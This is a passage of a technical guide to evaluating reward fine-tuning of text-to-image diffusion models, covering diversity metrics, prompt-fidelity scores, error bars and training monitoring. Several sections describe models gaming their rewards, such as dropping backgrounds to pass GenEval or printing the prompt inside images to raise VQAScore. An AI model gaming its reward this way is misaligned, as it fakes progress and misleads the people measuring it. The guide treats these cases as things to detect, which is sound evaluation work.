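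The table shows how one set of 40 unit-length embeddings would look under each convention.

| What is averaged | Value |
|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.750 |
| Cosine distance | 0.375 |
| Variance, dividing by 39 | 0.375 |
| Variance, dividing by 40 | 0.366 |
| Cosine distance, counting each image's zero distance to itself | 0.366 |
| Variance per coordinate, with 1,792 coordinates | 0.0002 |
| Distance without squaring | at most 0.866 |

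Liu, Xiao and colleagues report 0.359 for animal prompts. Doubling this gives 0.718, which is within 4% of the DRIFT figure, and different prompts could easily account for the remaining gap. The factor of two therefore probably explains the discrepancy, although they don't state exactly how they normalise the variance.

Dividing the fine-tuned model's score by the base model's removes any constant factor, so percentages are safer to compare between papers than raw values. They still depend on the embedding and on whether the distances are squared. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with plain GRPO on PickScore, the model kept 51% of the base model's diversity measured with DreamSim and 41% measured with CLIP, using the same formula. If every distance shrinks by the same proportion, a model that keeps 51% of the squared distance keeps 71% of the distance itself.

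### Two very different sets with the same average

Suppose a model makes 40 images for one prompt, and they form two groups of 20 exact duplicates. Suppose also that images from different groups have embeddings at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Of the 780 pairs, 20 · 20 = 400 contain one image from each group, and the other 380 have distance zero. The mean cosine distance is 400/780 ≈ 0.513.

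Now suppose another model makes 40 different images, with every pair 0.513 apart. Its mean cosine distance is also 0.513, so the two models have the same DreamSim diversity even though the first makes only two distinct images.

The Vendi score separates them. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of species in a population. With images there are no species to count, only similarities. So they put the similarities of all $n$ images into a matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$, and compute

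$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1, like the shares of species in a population. If all the images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If no two of the $n$ images are similar at all, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

For the two groups of duplicates, $K$ has two blocks of ones. The eigenvalues of $K/40$ are 0.5 and 0.5, with 38 zeros, and the score is exactly 2. For the evenly spaced images, every off-diagonal similarity is $c = 1 - 0.513 = 0.487$. The largest eigenvalue is $(1+39c)/40$, which again comes to 0.5, but the remaining half is now spread over 39 eigenvalues of $1/78$ each. The score is

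$$\exp\big(0.5\ln 2+0.5\ln 78\big)=\sqrt{156}\approx 12.5$$

The 12.5 is less than 40 because the images are still fairly similar to one another.

The average unsquared distance is 0.73 for the set with duplicates and 1.01 for the evenly spaced set, so it also distinguishes these two sets. But evenly spaced images that are closer together could have the same 0.73 average, so the average alone doesn't show whether a set contains duplicates.

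In practice, a model that produces duplicates can still have a high average dissimilarity. Friedman and Dieng compared models that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. A hidden Markov model ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

For images, $K$ can be the cosine similarity of DreamSim embeddings. One minus the LPIPS distance $d$ doesn't always work, because the matrix can then have negative eigenvalues, whose logarithms are undefined. Using $e^{-d/\tau}$ avoids this problem because LPIPS is a squared distance between weighted features, but the score then depends on $\tau$, and a small enough $\tau$ makes almost any set look diverse. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can also get a high Vendi score, so they recommend reporting the score alongside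 a measure of quality.

### How the number of images changes the score

The expected mean distance between pairs is the same whether you generate 10 images per prompt or 160, and more images only make the estimate less noisy. (This is true only if you leave out each image's distance to itself. With those zeros included, the average is too low by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, which is 2.5% for 40 images and 25% for four.)

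The Vendi score, by contrast, usually rises with the number of images but can never exceed it. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) also uses a related score called RKE, $1/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which counts effective images in much the same way but gives less weight to small eigenvalues. For evenly spaced images, the scores are as follows.

| Number of images | Mean cosine distance | Vendi | RKE |
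|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.513 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0.513 | 12.5 | 3.9 |
| 160 | 0.513 | 26.5 | 4.1 |

At 160 images, RKE is close to its limit of 4.2, while Vendi is still growing quickly. Real images aren't evenly spaced, so their scores will level off sooner, but a Vendi score from 16 images still can't be compared with one from 40. RKE is more stable but less sensitive. At 40 images, the duplicates score 2 and the evenly spaced set scores 3.9 on RKE, compared with 2 and 12.5 on Vendi.

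### Comparing with the base model's images

The scores so far use only the fine-tuned model's images, so they can't measure whether it still generates the same kinds of image as the base model. For example, the base model may put half its wolves in snow and half in forests. A fine-tuned model that generates only snow scenes, but varies the wolves more, could have the same DreamSim diversity and Vendi score as the base model.

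Recall against the base model would catch this. Let $B$ be the embeddings of the base model's images and $G$ those of the fine-tuned model's. Around each $g$ in $G$, draw a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in $G$, and call the radius $r_k(g)$. Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one ball:

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf 1\big[\,\|b-g\|\le r_k(g)\ \text{for some } g\in G\,\big]$$

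Liu and colleagues use $k=10$. In the wolf example, recall would drop to about half, because few of the forest scenes would lie inside any ball. New kinds of image don't raise recall, so a model that swapped forests for deserts would also lose half its recall.

Recall and Vendi can rank models differently. Friedman and Dieng tested three generators trained on cat photographs, measuring recall against those photographs. A diffusion model had the highest recall, 0.52, but the lowest Vendi score, 13.1. The highest Vendi score was 14.9. They suggest that the diffusion model may cover many kinds of cat while also producing many near-duplicates.

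The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how far the fine-tuned model's images as a whole have moved from the base model's. It uses 2,048 features from Inception-v3, an image classifier, and summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_B-\mu_G\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_B+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_B\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the base model's feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, changing only the standard deviation to 0.5 or 1.5, or only the mean to 0.5, gives an FID of 0.25. A higher FID can therefore mean less variety, more variety or just a change of style, and reward fine-tuning is supposed to change the images. FID isn't a diversity score, but it is useful for noticing drift that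 the other scores miss.

Recall and FID both need a baseline other than their perfect values. Liu and colleagues list the base model's recall as 1.0000 and its FID as 0.00, almost certainly because they compare its images with themselves. Even the base model would do worse with new seeds. Liu, Xiao and colleagues average the FID over prompts, with batches of 64 images, and the base model scores 216 on the animal prompts. Most of that is presumably estimation error, since 64 images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix of 2,048 features. Their DDPO model scores 312 on the same prompts, which is much less alarming compared with 216 than with zero. You can get such a baseline for your own run by generating a second set of base-model images with different seeds and scoring it as if it came from a fine-tuned model.

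### One score per prompt, or one for everything

You can compute a Vendi score for each prompt and average the results, or pool all the images and compute one score. The pooled score also counts differences between prompts. A completely collapsed model that generates only one distinct image for each of 40 prompts would score 1 on every prompt, but its pooled score could be as high as 40 if the images for different prompts had nothing in common.

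Papers don't always make clear which version they use. Liu and colleagues report a Vendi score of 78.96 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 40 images per prompt. A set of 40 images can't score more than 40, so they must have pooled the prompts. On 100 prompts the same base model scores 94.11, or 19% more, while its DreamSim diversity barely changes, from 0.748 to 0.751. The average of per-prompt scores is the better measure of diversity collapse, which concerns images of the same prompt.

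Per-prompt scores need several images of each prompt, though, and many collections have only one. Jalali and colleagues designed the Conditional Vendi score for this situation. It uses a second similarity matrix, $K_T$, which compares the prompts. Write $K_X$ for the matrix that compares the images, $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, and $H$ for the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues. The score is

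$$\text{Conditional Vendi}=\exp\Big(H\big(\tfrac1n K_X\odot K_T\big)-H\big(\tfrac1n K_T\big)\Big)$$

Multiplying the matrices means two images count as similar only if their prompts are similar too. The subtraction then removes the variety of the prompts. The ordinary Vendi score equals the Conditional Vendi score times a second factor, Information Vendi, which measures how much of the variety in the images is associated with the prompts.

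A set of two identical dog images and two identical cat images, with no similarity between a dog and a cat, has a Vendi score of 2. If all four images came from the prompt "an animal", every entry of $K_T$ is 1, so nothing is subtracted and the Conditional Vendi score is also 2, because the model supplied the variety. If two came from "a dog" and two from "a cat", and the text embedding treats these prompts as unrelated, then $K_T$ has the same blocks as $K_X$. Both entropies are $\ln 2$, so the Conditional Vendi score is 1.

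Jalali and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with Stable Diffusion XL and up to ten kinds of animal. Some prompts did not name the animal, such as "An animal is resting under a tree", and others did. The Vendi score rose with the number of kinds in both cases. The Conditional Vendi score rose clearly when the prompts did not name the animal, but only slightly when they did.

The Conditional Vendi score depends heavily on how similar the prompts are. If any two prompts are either identical or unrelated, it equals the geometric mean of the Vendi scores for each distinct prompt, weighted by the number of images. With 40 images of each of 40 unrelated prompts, you may as well compute the per-prompt scores directly. With one image for each of 1,600 unrelated prompts, both matrices in the formula are diagonal, and the score is 1 for every model, whether or not it has collapsed. Conditional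 Vendi is useful between these extremes, when a collection has few repeated prompts but many related ones.

The score also needs a lot of images. On captioned MS-COCO photographs, the plain version had not stabilized at 25,000 images. Jalali and colleagues therefore keep only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues and spread the weight of the rest evenly over them, which stabilizes the score before 15,000 images. A set of 1,600 images has only 1,600 eigenvalues, so this correction does nothing, and scores are comparable only between sets of the same size and the same prompts.

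### Putting an error bar on the score

A small drop in DreamSim diversity between two checkpoints may be due to chance. The 31,200 pairs in the 40-by-40 protocol aren't independent, because each image belongs to 39 pairs and some prompts allow more variety than others. Treating the pairs as independent makes the average look more precise than it is. To estimate how the model would do on similar prompts, it is safer to treat the 40 per-prompt scores as the data points.

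Resampling the prompts gives an error bar:

1. Draw 40 prompts at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Average their scores.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Two checkpoints should be compared by subtracting their scores prompt by prompt and resampling the differences. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across 40 prompts, but the differences between checkpoints have a standard deviation of only 0.05, because prompts that allow variety do so at both checkpoints. Each checkpoint's average then has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{40}\approx 0.024$, so a fall of 0.03 looks like noise. The average difference has a standard error of 0.008, so the same fall is nearly four standard errors.

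This method doesn't suit pooled scores. Drawing a prompt twice adds exact copies of its images, which lowers a pooled Vendi score and shrinks the balls used for recall. A better method for those scores is to leave out a random half of the prompts each time and compare both models on the same half.

If the interval is too wide, adding prompts usually helps more than adding images per prompt. With a total of 1,600 images, 100 prompts with 16 images each will usually give a more precise average distance than 40 prompts with 40 each, although a per-prompt Vendi score can be at most 16 when each prompt has only 16 images.

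Resampling prompts doesn't measure how much the result would change if you trained the model again. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation with each score, including 0.012 for the base model's DreamSim diversity. The base model wasn't fine-tuned, so at least that standard deviation must come from the choice of images or prompts. Liu, Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments with three random seeds, which is few but gives some idea of how much training runs differ.

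## Checking prompt fidelity with learned alignment scores

None of the diversity scores compares an image with its prompt. A model that generates varied windmills when prompted for a lighthouse can still have high DreamSim diversity, so prompt fidelity needs a separate check. Several learned scores take both the image and the prompt as input. Some measure fidelity, and others combine it with how attractive people find the image.

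### Scores of fidelity

CLIPScore is the simplest. CLIP learned from captioned web images to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,c)=\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x),\,f_{\text{text}}(c)\big)$$

VQAScore uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. In the form that Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, give, the score is the probability of a "Yes":

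$$\text{VQAScore}(x,c)=P\big(\text{Yes}\mid x,\ \text{“Does this image show } c\text{?”}\big)$$

GenEval breaks the prompt into parts instead. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 prompts from templates such as "a photo of three apples". They check each image in four steps:

1. Run an object detector, Mask2Former, and keep the objects it finds with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 if the prompt asks for a number of objects.
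2. Check that the requested objects are present, in the requested number.
3. For a position, compare the centres of the boxes around the two objects.
4. For a colour, cut out the object, replace the background with plain grey, and have CLIP pick the colour name that fits best.

An image passes only if every part is right. The final score is the average of the pass rates on the six tasks.

On 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80%, using a threshold that Ghosh and colleagues tuned separately for each task. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours but was 22 points behind on counting. The counting gap is probably because one vector has to represent the whole prompt, and web captions seldom depend on exact numbers.

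GenEval has trouble with objects that have holes in them, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. A reward that turns photographs into illustrations during fine-tuning could therefore lower the GenEval score even if every object is still in its place.

### Scores that mix fidelity with taste

PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 predict which image people would choose for a prompt. Their developers collected human choices or rankings and trained a network to give each image a score $s$, so that for images A and B

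$$P(\text{people choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

fits the data as well as possible. The choices behind PickScore came from users of a web app who had written the prompts themselves. For ImageReward and HPSv2, the developers hired annotators.

This training doesn't record why people preferred an image. If 73% of people choose a rich oil painting over the pencil sketch that the prompt asked for, the formula fits best when the painting scores 1 point higher. A generator trained on that score would learn to ignore the word "sketch".

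| Score | Network | Training data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | Web images and their captions | Fidelity |
| VQAScore | A vision-language model | Images with questions or descriptions | Fidelity |
| GenEval | Mask2Former and CLIP | Photographs with labelled objects; captioned web images | Fidelity, for objects, counts, colours and positions |
| PickScore, HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned | Human choices | Fidelity and taste |
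| ImageReward | BLIP, which combines image and text features before scoring | Human rankings | Fidelity and taste |
| HPSv3 | A vision-language model, fine-tuned | Human choices | Fidelity and taste |

The mixture can hide a large loss of fidelity. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used Flow-GRPO to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, on HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2.

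| Score | Base model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| CLIPScore | 0.315 | 0.283 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 |

The run looks successful on preference scores alone, but its CLIPScore fell. The fall is small in absolute terms, but it covers most of the range across the nine models in this comparison, which score between 0.283 and 0.328.

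A change of style might explain part of the GenEval loss, but people noticed a loss of fidelity too. Chen and colleagues also asked 20 people which of five models best matched a set of prompts without becoming repetitive. On prompts that named a tone, such as low-key lighting or black and white, people picked the base model 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO model 7.7%. On prompts that named an artistic style, the figures were 18.2% and 8.6%. Although Chen and colleagues call this a test of diversity, it also tests fidelity, because a colour image doesn't match a prompt that asks for black and white.

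Fidelity scores can also disagree. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2 alone, its scores from an object detector and an image–prompt matching model both fell, but its consistency grade on WISE, whose prompts require world knowledge, rose from 0.24 to 0.30. A single fidelity score isn't enough because a model can get better at inferring what a prompt implies while getting worse at drawing the right number of objects.

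### Why the training score can't test the training

A score used in training can't test that training, because both real improvement and reward hacking raise it. The same problem affects held-out scores to some degree. Write $q$ for the quality you care about, and suppose that

$$\text{training score}=q+u+a,\qquad \text{held-out score}=q+u+b$$

where $u$ is the error that the two scores share, and $a$ and $b$ are errors specific to each. Training can raise $q$, $u$ or $a$. If the held-out score doesn't move, the gain probably came from $a$. If it rises, the cause could be $q$ or $u$, and the score alone can't tell you which.

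Scores built on the same pretrained network, or backbone, share errors. PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetics predictor are all built on CLIP, so all three are likely to miss details that CLIP represents poorly. GenEval isn't fully independent of them either, since it uses CLIP to check colours.

Similar preference data has the same effect even when the backbones differ. If the annotators for HPSv2 and ImageReward both tended to like vivid colours, a model that learns to oversaturate its images will raise both scores. This could explain why ImageReward rose slightly while fidelity fell in Chen and colleagues' run, though people may really have found the images more attractive.

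Two scores can diverge even when they share a backbone. CLIPScore fell in that run even though HPSv2.1 is a fine-tuned CLIP. So a fall in a related score is fairly strong evidence that something went wrong, but a rise is only weak evidence that the run went well.

Testing on new prompts with the same score shows whether the model's behaviour carries over to other prompts. It doesn't solve the problem, because any hack that raises the score on the training prompts will probably raise it on new ones too.

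### Correct objects, missing backgrounds

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) give the clearest example of a hack that fidelity scores can miss. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium with PPO, using GenEval as the only reward, and the model's GenEval score rose from 0.20 to 0.98. The starting score is probably so low because they turned off classifier-free guidance. Since GenEval was both the reward and the test, the final score mainly shows that the optimiser worked.

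The images often had the right objects but simplified compositions and no backgrounds. Liang and colleagues show examples but don't measure how common this was. They report that a KL penalty mostly delayed the problem, and that adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward made it less severe but didn't eliminate it.

GenEval's design explains why this happens. Its prompts name objects but no setting, and none of its four steps rewards a background. The colour check replaces the background with grey. Training may slightly favour removing scenery, because a plain background probably helps the detector reach 0.9 confidence on every object in a counting prompt.

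An image of three apples on a white sheet matches the prompt "a photo of three apples", and both VQAScore and CLIPScore would probably rate it highly. By the strict definition, this isn't a loss of prompt fidelity, but the user has lost something that the base model provided unprompted.

A preference score is more likely to reveal that scenes have become simpler. In Hong and colleagues' object-detector run, Janus-Pro's HPSv2 and aesthetic scores clearly fell as its scenes grew simpler. DreamSim diversity may also fall, because the backgrounds no longer vary.

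Two other checks are more direct. You can add prompts that name a setting, such as "three apples on a kitchen table by a window", so that a missing background is clearly a fidelity failure. You can also ask a vision-language model about things the prompt doesn't mention. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does this for unrequested visual styles, with four yes/no questions about every evaluation image. For the apples, you could ask "Is the background blank?" about both the base model's images and the fine-tuned model's.

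### How the scores themselves go wrong

GenEval has become less accurate as generators have improved. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments on images from eight generators, with three people judging each image.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

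They attribute the gap to the detector and CLIP, both trained on older images. For example, GenEval's detector was trained on photographs that mostly show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people, so it can miss a table in a newer generator's image. *EPIC* (2026) gives similar evidence. Of 227 images that GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. That check is also automatic, and it leaves out images that GenEval passed, so it can't show how many of those were wrong.

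This drift matters even more when GenEval is the reward. Human raters score Stable Diffusion 3.5 large 7.4 points higher than GenEval does, so at least 7% of its images must satisfy the raters but fail GenEval. Fine-tuning could gain those points by making objects look more like the detector's training photographs, without getting any more prompts right.

Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 longer prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". A vision-language model answers one question about each object, attribute, count and relation. Their method, Soft-TIFA, averages the probabilities of the correct answers. The geometric mean better measures whether the image matches the whole prompt, because one clear failure lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary average. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric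 mean is 0.43.

Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scored a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore using the same vision-language model. The lead is small, and Soft-TIFA's designers built the benchmark for their method. VQAScore also lost more accuracy than Soft-TIFA on generators newer than the vision-language model. Soft-TIFA's values still aren't success rates, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 44.6% from Soft-TIFA but 31.0% from people.

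VQAScore can also be gamed in a simple way. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompts for a frozen generator. They warn that such a model can raise VQAScore by having the generator print the original prompt as a caption inside the image. They added HPSv3 to the reward because, in their view, only preference scores tend to penalise this. A fine-tuned generator could presumably learn to do the same, much as Black and colleagues' generator learned to write "sixx" above its turtles.

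Preference scores often miss malformed objects. On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and defective images, ImageReward scored the clean image higher 68% of the time (counting ties as half) and HPSv2 53%. With so few pairs, 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. The LAION aesthetics predictor scored the clean image higher only 42% of the time, so it may be slightly biased towards defective images. You will probably have to look at the images yourself to catch defects such as extra arms.

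### A working set of checks

Four checks cover most of these failures. Run all of them on the base model too, with the same prompts, seeds and sampler settings.

GenEval 2 is the better compositional test for current generators, and the original GenEval can't test a run that trained on it. With one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses one image per prompt to track checkpoints and four for the final evaluation, which is sensible.

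**A question-answering score.** Use VQAScore on prompts like those your users write, including some that name a style, a lighting or a setting. If you also run GenEval 2, choose a vision-language model from a different developer, since two scores from the same model share its mistakes. Averages can hide losses, so borrow an idea that Khanuja and colleagues use in training and measure how far each prompt falls below its base-model average:

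$$\text{shortfall}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ v_k^{\text{base}}-v_k\big)$$

Here $v_k$ is the average VQAScore for prompt $k$. With two prompts, if one gains 0.2 and the other loses 0.2, the overall average doesn't change, but the shortfall is 0.1. Noise alone makes the shortfall positive, so it helps to also compute the shortfall for a second set of base-model images.

Checking with a preference score from a different family than the training reward is meant to catch blank backgrounds, printed captions and other changes that leave the requested objects intact. ImageReward suits models trained on PickScore or HPSv2, and either of those suits models trained on ImageReward. For models trained on a detector, any of the three will do.

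A small human review can use 100 prompts, with one image per model generated from the same seed, then shuffled and unlabelled. For each image, the reviewer ticks off the parts of the prompt that are right, then answers a separate question about whether the objects are well formed. Kamath and colleagues asked about fidelity and quality separately so that an ugly but correct image wouldn't count as incorrect. It helps to include a few prompts with "no" or "without", because *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of an automatic evaluator failing on negation, although its purpose is to promote a rival evaluator. Asking people to pick their favourite image is less useful here, since it doesn't show how many prompts each model got wrong.

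A review of this size can detect only large losses. Suppose the fine-tuned model fails 15 prompts that the base model got right, and gets 5 right that the base model failed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so a net loss of 10 prompts in 100 is close to the smallest that the review can reliably distinguish from chance.

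## Reading reward, diversity and fidelity together during training

Any one of reward, diversity and prompt fidelity can look good while another is getting worse. To notice this in time, you need to measure all three on the same images, from before training starts until it ends.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Score the base model on the prompts, seeds and sampler settings that you will use for the whole run. Then score it again with new seeds. The gap between the two results shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.
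2. Save the weights often, and evaluate checkpoints at fixed intervals with the same prompts and seeds each time.
3. Plot every checkpoint as a point, with average reward on the horizontal axis and DreamSim diversity on the vertical axis, and join the points in training order. This is the reward–diversity curve. It starts at the base model and usually runs to the right and down.
4. Plot the held-out scores against training steps, including at least one fidelity score and one preference score from a different family than the reward.
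5. Look at a grid of images from each checkpoint.

The reward in the plot should come from the evaluation images, because training batches use different prompts and often a different sampler. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each checkpoint on 1,080 images, 24 for each of 45 prompts. Evaluation adds a moderate amount of computation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, each round of training generates 256 images, so evaluating 1,600 images every 50 rounds would add 12.5% to the number of images generated.

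If you evaluate too rarely, you can miss the whole collapse in diversity. *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) shows images from RAM, a fast fine-tuning method, converging on similar layouts and appearances within 30 updates. LoRA weights take up little space, so you can save many checkpoints, evaluate a few, and then evaluate more around the point where the curve bends.

Kim and colleagues' figure is also a good model for the image grid. All the images in a column start from the same noise, and each row comes from a later point in training. If the model is collapsing, the images within a row look more alike further down the grid. It helps to choose some of the prompts before training, so that you can't pick flattering ones afterwards, and to add the prompts whose images have lost the most diversity or fidelity relative to the base model.

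Average diversity can hide differences between prompts. If half the prompts collapse completely and the other half don't change, the average falls by about as much as if every prompt had lost half its diversity. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) plots reward against diversity separately for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. PPO has the lowest diversity for all four, so its low diversity there isn't caused by one unusual prompt. With 40 prompts, a histogram of how much diversity each prompt has kept shows whether the loss is widespread or limited to a few prompts.

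### What common patterns suggest

In this table, "up" and "down" mean changes larger than the gap between the two sets of base-model images.

| Reward | Diversity | Held-out scores | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Level | Up | Real improvement, or an error that the scores share | A blind comparison by people |
| Up | Down | Up | Better images from a narrower range | An earlier checkpoint, or another run at the same reward |
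| Up | Down | Flat | Collapse onto something that only the reward model likes | The grid, for a feature that nearly every image has |
| Up | Any | Fidelity down, preference up or flat | Attractive images that ignore parts of the prompt | The fidelity shortfall, especially on prompts that name a style |
| Up | Down | Fidelity up, preference down | Correct objects in emptier scenes | A yes/no question about blank backgrounds |
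| Up | Up | Down | Artefacts or random detail that count as variety | The images at full size |
| Level | Down | Level | Narrowing that continues after the reward stops improving | The spread of rewards among images of one prompt |
| Level | Level | Level | Too low a learning rate, too strong a KL penalty, or a reward full of ties | The same spread, then the training settings |
| Sudden jump | Sudden jump | Sudden jump | A change in the evaluation | Guidance, number of steps, image size and prompt list |

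These causes are only starting points for diagnosis, because different problems can produce the same pattern. A held-out score may stay flat because the model is hacking its reward, or because the score was already near its maximum. You can rule out the second explanation by checking whether the base model's score left room for improvement.

The FLUX model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned produces attractive images that don't match parts of the prompt. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 model that Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval produces the correct objects, but in emptier scenes.

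GRPO can keep pushing the model toward the top-scoring image even when the differences in reward are tiny, so diversity can keep falling after the reward levels off. This is easy to overlook because the reward plot looks as though training has finished. Training past this point reduces variety without improving the reward.

The timing of the changes also helps in choosing which grids to inspect first. If the held-out preference score rises with the reward for 300 steps and then flattens while the reward keeps climbing, the inspection should start with the grids from step 300.

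### Reading a published table

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with plain GRPO and again with a KL penalty (GRPO-KL, β = 0.001). These are their results on 40 prompts with 40 images each.

| Model | Reward | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.265 | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.199 | 36.9 |
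| GRPO-KL | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.110 | 0.295 | 43.7 |

GRPO raised the reward from 0.265 to 0.593, and every measure of diversity fell by about half or more. Four rows of the pattern table fit a rising reward with falling diversity, and only the held-out scores distinguish them. The results don't include a fidelity score or a held-out preference score for these models, so we can't tell which row applies. The rewards are PickScores that Liu and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their ratio depends on where zero is set, so the increase doesn't mean the images became twice as good.

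GRPO-KL has higher DreamSim diversity than GRPO, but this doesn't show that the KL penalty preserved diversity, because GRPO-KL also has a lower reward. A plain GRPO run stopped earlier might have had the same reward and just as much diversity, so the penalty may only have slowed training down. CLIP diversity is also practically the same for both models, so whether GRPO-KL is more diverse depends on the measure.

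The base model's recall is 1.000 by construction, so the fall to 0.199 doesn't mean that 80% of the base model's variety was lost. Liu and colleagues also tested CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding during sampling and leaves the weights unchanged. Its recall is only 0.661 even though its DreamSim diversity, 0.781, is higher than the base model's, so recall can fall substantially without any loss of variety.

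The Vendi score is also easy to misread because it pools images from all the prompts. The base model's score of 79 shows this, since the 40 images for a single prompt could score at most 40. GRPO's 36.9 therefore doesn't mean that about 37 of the 40 images for each prompt are distinct. A pooled score below 40 can't even rule out total collapse, though the DreamSim diversity of 0.380 does.

The KL penalty does better in the other experiments. With HPSv2 as the reward, GRPO-KL scores higher than GRPO on both reward (0.596 to 0.541) and DreamSim diversity (0.434 to 0.425), so we can tell it is ahead without first matching the models on either measure. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore, the rewards are about equal and GRPO-KL is more diverse.

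The HPSv2 result, however, is less certain than it looks, because GRPO has the higher reward on a longer list of 100 prompts, 0.671 to 0.653. Liu and colleagues also list a single random seed for every setting, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

### Comparing runs at the same reward or the same diversity

Suppose you evaluate two runs every 200 steps and get these invented results.

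| Steps | Slow run: reward | Slow run: diversity | Fast run: reward | Fast run: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 600 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

If you compare only the final checkpoints, the slow run seems better at preserving variety, with 0.44 to the fast run's 0.36. But the fast run has gone further. To compare them at the same reward, take the slow run's final reward, 0.55, and estimate how diverse the fast run was when it passed that point. For a target reward $r$ between neighbouring checkpoints $(r_1,d_1)$ and $(r_2,d_2)$, linear interpolation gives

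$$w=\frac{r-r_1}{r_2-r_1},\qquad d=(1-w)\,d_1+w\,d_2$$

The fast run's rewards on either side are 0.48 and 0.62, so $w=0.5$ and $d=0.53$. At the same reward, the fast run is clearly more diverse, which reverses the ranking from the final checkpoints.

You can also match diversity and compare rewards. Interpolating between steps 400 and 600, the fast run reaches the slow run's final diversity of 0.44 at about step 440. Its reward there is about 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the slow run. Matching reward makes sense if you need a certain quality and want as much variety as possible, and matching diversity makes sense if you need a certain amount of variety.

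Comparisons at equal training time have the same weakness as comparisons of final checkpoints. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) tests three values of a discount factor while training on the aesthetic score. Larger values raise the reward faster, with lower diversity and alignment scores. The training curves would look much the same whether larger values cause more collapse for each unit of reward or only move the model faster along the same trade-off between reward and the other two scores.

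In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) plot the aesthetic score against GPU hours to measure training speed, and against KL divergence from the base model to measure how far the model drifts as reward rises. Their redesign of an existing method gains reward faster than the original, but its KL divergence at a given reward is about the same. On GenEval, they could compare only speed because they took the original method's results from a figure in another paper.

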